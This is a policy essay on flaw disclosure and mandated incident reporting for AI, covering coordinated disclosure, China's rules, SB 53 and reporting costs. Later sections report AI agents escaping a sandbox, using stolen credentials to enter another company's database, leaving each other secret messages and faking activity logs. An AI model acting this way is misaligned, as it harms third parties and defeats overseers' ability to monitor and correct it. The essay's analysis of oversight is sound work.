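Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. If she tells only the developer, it can start work on a defense or ignore her. If she tells officials, they could warn the likely targets, though an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw for its own use. If she tells the public, customers can protect themselves and journalists can press for a repair, but criminals learn of the flaw too.

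She also has to decide when and how much to tell each of them. The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the problem. A customer needs to know only that the flaw exists, how serious it is and what to do until it is fixed. Hardly anyone outside the company needs a ready-made attack.

The usual compromise in software is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, and the two agree on when to publish it, ideally after the maker has released a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day limit. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway, so a maker that ignores a report risks embarrassment. When a flaw affects many companies, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can notify them together.

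How long the maker should get depends partly on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw in the meantime. If that chance is a hypothetical 5% a month, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, over three months. If cheap AI tools raise it to 20% a month, it becomes 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and keeping the flaw secret for 90 days is much riskier. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real rate for AI-found flaws, but there are signs that it is rising. During the ten days of OpenAI's scan, other contributors patched more than 100 further Linux flaws of the same general kind, and people were publicly discussing roughly 300 more. Many people were searching the same code, though these counts don't show how often two of them found the same flaw.

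### Does publication speed up repairs?

The best-known evidence that publication puts pressure on software makers comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). In that study, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment once the flaw was public. For example, if a company's chance of releasing a patch on a given day rose from 2% to 5%, the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20.

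The flaws that became public may have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by being easier to understand and therefore easier to fix. The estimate also covers only the effect of publication itself. Coordinated disclosure relies on companies hurrying before publication, and a company that expects publication on day 90 has a similar reason to do so, but the estimate does not directly measure that effect.

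A later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute seems to point the other way. It analyzed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that publishing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a critical head start. Publishing the code early also didn't make companies treat the fix as more urgent, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

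The two findings are compatible. Arora and colleagues studied the companies that write patches, while Kenna and Cyentia studied the security of corporate networks, whose owners mostly can't respond to a threat until someone else writes the patch. Kenna and Cyentia also studied attack code, which helps criminals much more than a warning does. Their sample contains only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't show how often early publication does no harm. Still, the two studies together support publishing a warning on a deadline and holding back attack code until people have had a chance to install the patch.

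### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report security flaws in products they make or use to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish attack code. Parts of this resemble coordinated disclosure, with the large difference that a government receives every reported flaw while it can still be exploited.

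Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. China's industry ministry has to share them with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. That team runs its own database, whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Another partner is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

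This is strong evidence that state hackers can get the reports and weaker evidence that they use them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and named the rule as a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. Some of the most direct evidence of misuse is from 2017, before the rule existed, when the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was holding back serious flaws from its own public database so that its hackers could use them. Under a separate scheme, the ministry also requires 151 partner companies to supply it with a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year, so repealing the 48-hour rule would not cut off its supply.

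China's foreign ministry defends the rule as a way "to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure" of information about flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The ministry adds that the regulations support giving this information directly to product makers, including foreign ones.

The record gives some reason to doubt that the ministry reliably passes reports on. A Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry wasn't passing reports on, because the flaws should have appeared in the database once the makers had patched them. A foreign company that obeyed the rule told them that it got no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products, and that it was hearing much less from researchers in China. This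 is one company's account, but it is consistent with the figures.

The rule may also discourage researchers from telling makers first. In late November 2021, an Alibaba employee privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, to its volunteer maintainers, as Western security teams ask researchers to do. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not reported the flaw promptly to the ministry, according to the Atlantic Council. An American review board worried that such penalties would deter researchers from coordinated disclosure (Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* quotes its report).

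Cary and Del Rosso considered whether the United States should copy part of China's system by making companies send Washington the same vulnerability reports they send Beijing. They advised against it because the government can't defend private networks, and because companies took only about nine days to patch reported flaws in 2018 and 2019, which left officials little time to act on the reports. A central collection of flaws would also attract foreign spies. They wanted the bodies that catalog flaws to publish faster, perhaps with a public ranking of how long each body takes. But they acknowledged that China's database might help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a patch is ready, if those companies can see the reports.

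### Later rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union also makes companies report flaws to officials, but only flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Under Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of a product with digital parts must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, telling officials adds less danger than it does under China's rule, though other attackers could still benefit from a leak.

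These duties began to apply on September 11, 2026, so it is too early to know whether they speed up repairs. They also cover AI only partly, because the Act applies to products that people buy or install and mostly leaves out software that exists only as an online service, which is how many people use chatbots.

The June 2026 US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's scans, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days late. A White House official told reporters that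 engineers from industry and government were working on the repairs together.

The Treasury is an unusual place for a cybersecurity program, but banks are obvious targets and welcomed it. The president of the American Bankers Association said its success would depend on whether small banks got timely information and practical help, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a large bank can afford to scan its own software with a frontier model and a rural one probably can't.

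Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system at risk. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well (FedScoop, *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). Companies have reasons not to participate. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws (Pape, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, 2026). A report is a dated record of what the bank knew, which could hurt the bank if it then takes months to act. Congress could forbid the use of such reports in court, but that would take evidence away from customers who were harmed.

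When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and the program could not order anyone to fix vulnerabilities (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). A month later, experts still thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). The law firm Wiley wrote in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that by September the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were managing the program jointly.

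Cary and Del Rosso's findings raise the question of whether the Pentagon could use submitted flaws for spying. The order has the Treasury consult the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon that defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and it contains no rule against using submitted flaws this way. That doesn't mean anyone does so, and participants would quickly leave a voluntary program if they suspected it. But a written ban would have little downside and would give foreign software makers a reason to take part.

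Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, including those that AI finds. The section of the order that creates it does not mention jailbreaks or other flaws in AI models.

### Reporting flaws in models

People who find flaws in models have to choose among many reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 of them, run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and groups that collect reports of AI incidents. One form had 53 fields, while another had seven. Only three channels let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

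Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A company gains nothing from making its competitors safer, so one would expect this without a duty to share. Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't protect those competitors either. If a researcher tells one developer, waits 90 days and publishes after it has added a defense, every other developer with the same flaw learns of it when attackers do.

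FLARE-AI is a free online form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and it builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. It covers accidents as well as attacks, because a model can do harm without anyone intending it. Researchers must answer six questions and can fill in up to 30 fields for a full report. They can send the report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The form keeps no copies on a central server, so a spy has no central store of flaws to steal. It doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence may be a crime, and directs people to the proper authorities instead.

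Telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking a report before the publication date, the chance that at least one of ten companies leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That risk is probably worth accepting for a flaw that affects all ten, since nine of them would otherwise be undefended when the details came out, but not for a flaw in one company's filter. FLARE-AI leaves the decision about whom to tell to the person who found the flaw, who may not know which other models are affected and could break the law or a company's terms by trying to find out. Longpre and colleagues therefore want legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

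The form's designers consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions by entering flaws they had already found. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to respond faster, and the form cannot make a developer respond.

### Adapting the software rules to models

For ordinary software, the evidence favors telling the maker first, setting a deadline, and publishing a warning without attack code. It counts against requiring people to report unrepaired flaws to an agency that hacks or shares its reports with hackers. The Commerce rule would have done fairly well by that standard, since the Bureau of Industry and Security is not a spy agency, but much would have depended on whether spy agencies could have asked it for the test results.

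The case for telling governments about vulnerabilities is different for AI models than for other software. Cary and Del Rosso thought officials could do little in the nine days before a typical software patch. If a weakness in a model has no clean repair, officials may have months to protect the likely targets of an attack. They might ask companies that make DNA to order to watch for certain requests, or tell hospitals to expect a kind of fraud. For that, they need to know what the flaw lets people do, but not the input that triggers it. Leaving the input out of the report makes a leak much less harmful and helps protect the developer's trade secrets.

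Deadlines are less certain to work on models. The companies that Arora and colleagues studied could write a patch when publication embarrassed them. A model developer under the same pressure might rush out a filter that blocks little beyond the published example, so the number of repairs would rise while the model stayed about as easy to misuse. The developer might also restrict who can use the model, which would protect people but also shut out some honest customers. No study has measured which of these happens, or how often criminals use published jailbreaks.

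A testing body such as CAISI could collect some of this evidence with existing methods. It would keep a confidential set of reported jailbreaks, rerun them and close variants on every frontier model 30 and 90 days after each was reported, and publish how many still worked on each model. If the original jailbreaks failed but the variants worked, the deadline would have led developers to block specific inputs without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

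## Does mandated disclosure change what companies do?

A company can disclose a flaw without fixing it, so a disclosure law might inform the public without making anyone safer. Mines, water utilities, surgeons and factories faced disclosure requirements long before frontier AI existed, and researchers have measured what followed. California's law on frontier AI developers has a much shorter record.

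### Mine safety records in financial reports

On April 5, 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, then added a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The section requires companies that own US mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. If a federal inspector issues an order over an imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days.

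Federal mine inspectors had been posting the same records online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, but few people looked at them. In 2015 the agency's website ranked 54,506th among American sites. Because the new rule revealed no new facts, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could measure what happens when already public facts reach a larger audience.

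Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. They found that the rule reduced injuries by 13% and citations per hour of inspection by about 11%. To illustrate the injury estimate with made-up totals, suppose injuries fell from 100 a year to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 92 in the second. The second group shows roughly what would have happened without the rule, so the rule's effect is the difference between 92 and 80, a fall of 13%.

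Injuries are the better measure, because companies had to publish citations and deaths but not most injuries. An owner who only wanted to improve the published record had little direct reason to prevent an injury such as a broken arm.

Some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. When a company announced an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41% on average, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Mutual funds cut their holdings, and funds that promise socially responsible investing cut them most. Both reactions were weaker when a citation appeared only on the inspectors' website.

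Injuries fell, but coal miners at the covered companies also produced less per hour. The paper's abstract gives the fall in productivity as about 0.9%, but its introduction describes extra labor costs worth about 0.9% of revenue, which is probably a larger effect. If wages came to a quarter of revenue, for example, labor costs would have risen by 3.6%. Paperwork can't explain much of this, since the SEC expected companies to copy the records cheaply from the inspectors' website. Most likely the miners worked more slowly because they were being more careful. Disclosure can slow production, as opponents of mandates argue, but in this case the slowdown and the fall in injuries probably had the same cause.

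The study's main weakness is that Congress acted after a disaster, and public anger alone might have made listed companies more careful than private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 law that followed two accidents in West Virginia and applied to every mine. Mines owned by listed and private companies responded alike to that law, and their records had moved in parallel from 2000 until Dodd-Frank. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Upper Big Branch killed twice as many people as the 2006 accidents and may have embarrassed listed companies more.

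The study is also less encouraging for AI than the size of the effect suggests. Federal inspectors visit each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice. The companies only had to repeat the inspectors' findings, whereas AI developers mostly report on themselves.

### Water, surgery, stolen data and pollution

Water utilities provide similar evidence. Massachusetts utilities had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants, and the larger ones had to mail it directly. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that these larger utilities then violated fewer drinking-water standards. Customers can't switch water supplier, so embarrassment or pressure on local politicians probably caused the improvement. However, utilities test their own water, so part of the drop may come from detecting fewer violations.

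Publishing performance figures can also make people avoid cases that would hurt their record. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. A surgeon with 90 patients at a 1% risk of death and ten at a 20% risk should expect a death rate of 2.9%, and can cut it to 1% by refusing the ten. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that the adjustment missed. In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in these states with patients elsewhere. They found that doctors had begun to avoid the sickest patients, who fared worse as a result. The data covered only the first years of the policy, so surgeons and officials may have improved matters later.

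A developer that reports test results could similarly leave out the tests its model is likely to fail. Unlike the surgeon, it doesn't have to turn anyone away, so nobody outside the company would notice.

Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data are the closest parallel to AI incident reporting. American states adopted them at different times, so Sasha Romanosky and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. In 2011 they reported a small drop in identity theft. The effect is hard to measure because much identity theft has nothing to do with a company's breach and many victims never report it.

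Factories have published their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory since the late 1980s. Reported releases fell a great deal afterward. This is weaker evidence than the mine study because factories estimate their own releases, can switch to chemicals that aren't on the list, and might have cut pollution anyway because of other rules.

In late 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency cut back reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory by letting more factories file a short form that gave no quantities. Congress reversed the change in 2009. Anyone who wanted to know whether those factories polluted more in the meantime needed the quantities they had stopped reporting. The effects of ending federal AI reporting in 2025 are even harder to assess, because the only survey under the 2023 executive order was confidential and the public has no earlier figures to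 compare with later ones.

### Confidential reports without punishment

American aviation gets some of its most candid safety information by promising not to punish the people who provide it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize an unintentional mistake that someone reports promptly. Since the reports can't damage a particular airline's reputation, the people who write them have little reason to make events sound better than they were. But they choose what to report, so the reports can't show how often a mistake happens or whether one airline is safer than another.

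Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, suggest something similar for AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law could let developers combine and anonymize some reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for finding a problem. But there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess whose model a report described. The idea would work best for minor failures that several companies share.

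### What California has received so far

SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

Publishing frameworks was easy for the major developers because they already had them. Cal OES acknowledges this on the web page where it collects reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but adds that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". OpenAI responded most visibly to the new state laws. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its own bill, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the rules of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq. The laws evidently influenced what OpenAI wrote, but it is harder to tell whether they influenced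 how the company tests or guards its models.

The larger change is that a developer can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute cites this as one reason to favor mandated transparency. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets the same maximum penalty for breaking a framework as for lying, $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the law's heavier duties begin.

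The Midas Project's complaint in February 2026 tested how far a company is bound by its own promise. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

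OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 required little more than honesty about "a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

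The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court has yet fined a developer under SB 53. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks $2,500 per violation, a figure that doesn't come from SB 53, so the case seems to rest mainly on other laws.

The dispute also suggests that SB 53 could give developers a perverse incentive to write vaguer frameworks. A developer that promises to act "as appropriate" runs much less risk than one that promises specific actions, which the attorney general can check. Zhu's finding that most changed commitments became weaker is consistent with this, but pressure from competitors could have had the same effect.

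Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" without verifying that companies carry them out. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. If OpenAI had said in the report that it had installed the safeguards, outsiders would have had no good way to check.

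### An attack that nobody had to report

California has not published a count of the incident reports it has received, and its first summary is due in 2027. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the reports through public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services shares them with legislators and the governor, and may remove what companies call trade secrets. Developers must also send the office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months, unless they name another "reasonable schedule".

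There may be very few incident reports to count. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local). She also said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report.

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, even though the models had used stolen credentials to enter another company's database. Under the state's reading, OpenAI could legally have said nothing. It went public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

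SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois copied the definition. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under this definition, a spy could copy a model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but the incident has to meet three conditions at once:

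- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings make the first condition much easier to meet, but they came after Snow had told the hearing that the attack didn't qualify.

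Accounts of the second condition differ. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to see whether a model would deceive the company. Their reading fits the wording better. Officials would most want to know when a model surprises its developer by cheating during an unrelated test.

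The third condition is the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and almost any gain in ability makes a future catastrophe somewhat more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody investigates it, and reports are meant to let officials start investigating. They would require reports of unexpected behavior, serious security failures and signs of advanced biological or hacking skill, even when nobody is hurt. They would also let an agency refine the list, since events that are surprising this year may be routine later.

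The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, so even with a mandatory report, officials would not have known how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral may have had no such incidents, or may have chosen not to disclose them. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but it had no equivalent rule that would have shown which was true. Meta later disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to a May incident it had not disclosed, in which agents had taken over a German website.

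### How AI reporting compares

Mine owners had to publish figures that anyone could compare, investors could punish a bad record, and an owner who changed the figures would have contradicted the inspectors' database. These conditions are much weaker for frontier developers.

Comparable figures are mostly missing. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for its disclosures, so each developer defines its own danger levels and chooses its own tests. Readers can see whether one company has kept its promises but can't easily rank two companies. A cautious company that makes strict promises is more likely to violate SB 53 than a careless one that makes loose promises. If the state set a short list of tests for every developer, including tests that models are likely to fail, developers could not avoid hard tests the way the surgeons avoided difficult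 patients. Arnold and Llerena want the law to set a minimum for risk assessments of unreleased models too, because requiring developers to report but not to test can discourage testing.

An audience for safety disclosures exists, but much of the most important information doesn't reach it. The Hugging Face attack shows how much pressure public knowledge can create, though none of that pressure came from a report under SB 53. Within four months of the disclosure, legislators had held a hearing, Newsom had ordered his agencies to propose stricter rules and the attorney general had sued. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he accepted that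 the protections might be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

If OpenAI had filed a confidential report instead, only the Office of Emergency Services, and later the governor and legislators, would have known. The office can't order a developer to repair anything. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports do little good at a state agency with limited authority, and note that some state laws limit what officials can share about internal models. Federal agencies are better placed to act on threats to national security, but SB 53's incident reports go to the state.

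SB 53 punishes false statements, the condition it comes closest to meeting, but the attorney general has to discover them first. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $100,000, which is trivial to a frontier developer. Damage to the developer's reputation might cost more. Sending someone to inspect the records, as is done in mines, would help more than raising the penalty.

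Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53's approach, want the government to receive fuller information on serious incidents. Newsom has gone further, asking agencies in a September order how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and accept outside evaluators, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released on November 18, propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Politics may explain part of the change, since Newsom is a likely presidential candidate and in 2024 vetoed a bill with mandatory audits and a shutdown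 requirement, but the proposals address the main gaps in SB 53.

If legislators adopt the stricter rules, researchers will struggle to repeat the mine study. California's law covers any major frontier developer whose models Californians can use, so there would be no comparison group like the privately owned mines. The best available comparison would be between each company's incidents before and after the stricter rules begin. California would have to start collecting reports of escapes and near misses, including harmless ones, before the rules change.

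## What reporting costs, and whether it matters in a race

People who want faster AI development worry most that the United States will lose its lead over China. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3. David Sacks of the White House responded that the country should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Whether that argument applies to reporting depends on how much staff time the reports take, what the safety tests cost, and whether developers have to delay releases.

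### Paperwork

The Federal Register notice for the Commerce rule gives a reporting burden of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry. At $200 an hour for a lawyer's or engineer's time, that would have cost $1 million. Divided among 15 companies, the most the Commerce Department expected the rule to cover, it is about 333 hours or $67,000 each. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, which is about $7.7 million an hour, so it takes in the industry's yearly cost in about eight minutes.

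The notice does not explain how officials reached 5,000 hours, and an agency has some reason to make its own rule look cheap. There are few independent estimates, and they are poor. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies covered by the Commerce rule, and their cost estimates were much higher than the government's. For New York's law on frontier models, a chatbot's unverified answer, posted online as *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, gives 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year afterward. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost one company about half a million dollars. These chatbot estimates are guesses, but even if the Commerce Department's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would pay only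 about $670,000 a year.

Official estimates for the other laws don't settle the matter. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The European Union's code of practice says only that managing severe risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. That article cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but the estimate is for a "high-risk system", the EU's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, not for a frontier model.

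Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to list the models it uses. After that, it could base its public disclosures on the confidential summaries it already owes California and New York. They did not estimate the cost in money or hours.

Running a regulator costs far more than filing reports. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, most of which the state would recover through fees, assessments and penalties. If ten companies split a $30 million bill equally, each would pay $3 million, about 45 times its share of the Commerce rule's paperwork costs. Critics who describe the cost of regulation often have a cost like this in mind.

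### The tests

Testing a model is probably much more expensive than writing up the results. A company that employs 20 red-teaming specialists at $400,000 each per year spends $8 million a year before paying for computing power. The Commerce rule would not have added to testing costs because it required no tests. A law that required testing would add the cost of any tests beyond those companies already run.

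Reporting may not cost the largest developers much. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for passages describing practices similar to the safety measures in a draft of the EU's code. It found precedents for various measures in the draft. Because those passages show what companies say they do, a testing mandate would add little cost for a developer that has kept its word, while other developers would have to pay for work they had already promised.

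Testing may also slow work in a less visible way if people become more careful, as the coal miners probably did. No one has measured this effect for AI developers.

### How a delay compares with the American lead

The Commerce rule would not have delayed any release. SB 53 is slightly stricter, since a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A company without a finished report would have to delay deployment, but staff can write the report during the final weeks of testing.

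A government review can significantly delay a release. The June 2026 order provides for voluntary access up to 30 days before release, after a dispute over whether officials should have 90 days or 30. Whether 30 days is a long time depends on how far ahead American companies are.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Two earlier Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1, had trailed by 95 and 130 days when they came out.

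Most other estimates are a little longer. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that in September Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, and Epoch AI put it at four. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed six months for that model because he thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The lead is therefore between three and seven months, and it has been shrinking.

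Suppose an American developer plans to release new models on January 1, April 1 and July 1, but must now wait for a 30-day review of each. Each release is 30 days late if work on the next model continues during the review, so a 93-day lead falls to 63 days and stays there. But if staff can't start on the next model until officials have finished with the last one, the delays add up to 30, 60 and then 90 days, and by the third model the lead is down to three days. Whether development continues during the review therefore matters at least as much as how long the review takes. If officials ran their tests while the company finished its own, there might be no delay at all.

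Even a real delay to release sets a developer back less than it seems to, because its own researchers can use the model in the meantime, and so can the military if the company agrees. Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation, so a later American release gives them that material later. Thezvi thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success, though far from all of it.

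After Kimi K3 came out, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggested that strong open models could make the government question whether to slow OpenAI and Anthropic with pre-release reviews, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. That is a fair question about reviews, but it has little bearing on a quarterly report, which doesn't shorten the companies' lead.

### What China requires of its own developers

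Chinese developers also have to report to their government, in some respects more than American ones do. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials expect this before launch, so the Chinese requirement can delay a release in a way the Commerce rule could not. Officials inspecting a provider can also ask where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

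A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Since November 2025, separate rules have required most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. The 48-hour rule on software flaws also applies.

American and European deadlines are longer. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York allows 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The EU's code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten if a model causes someone's death.

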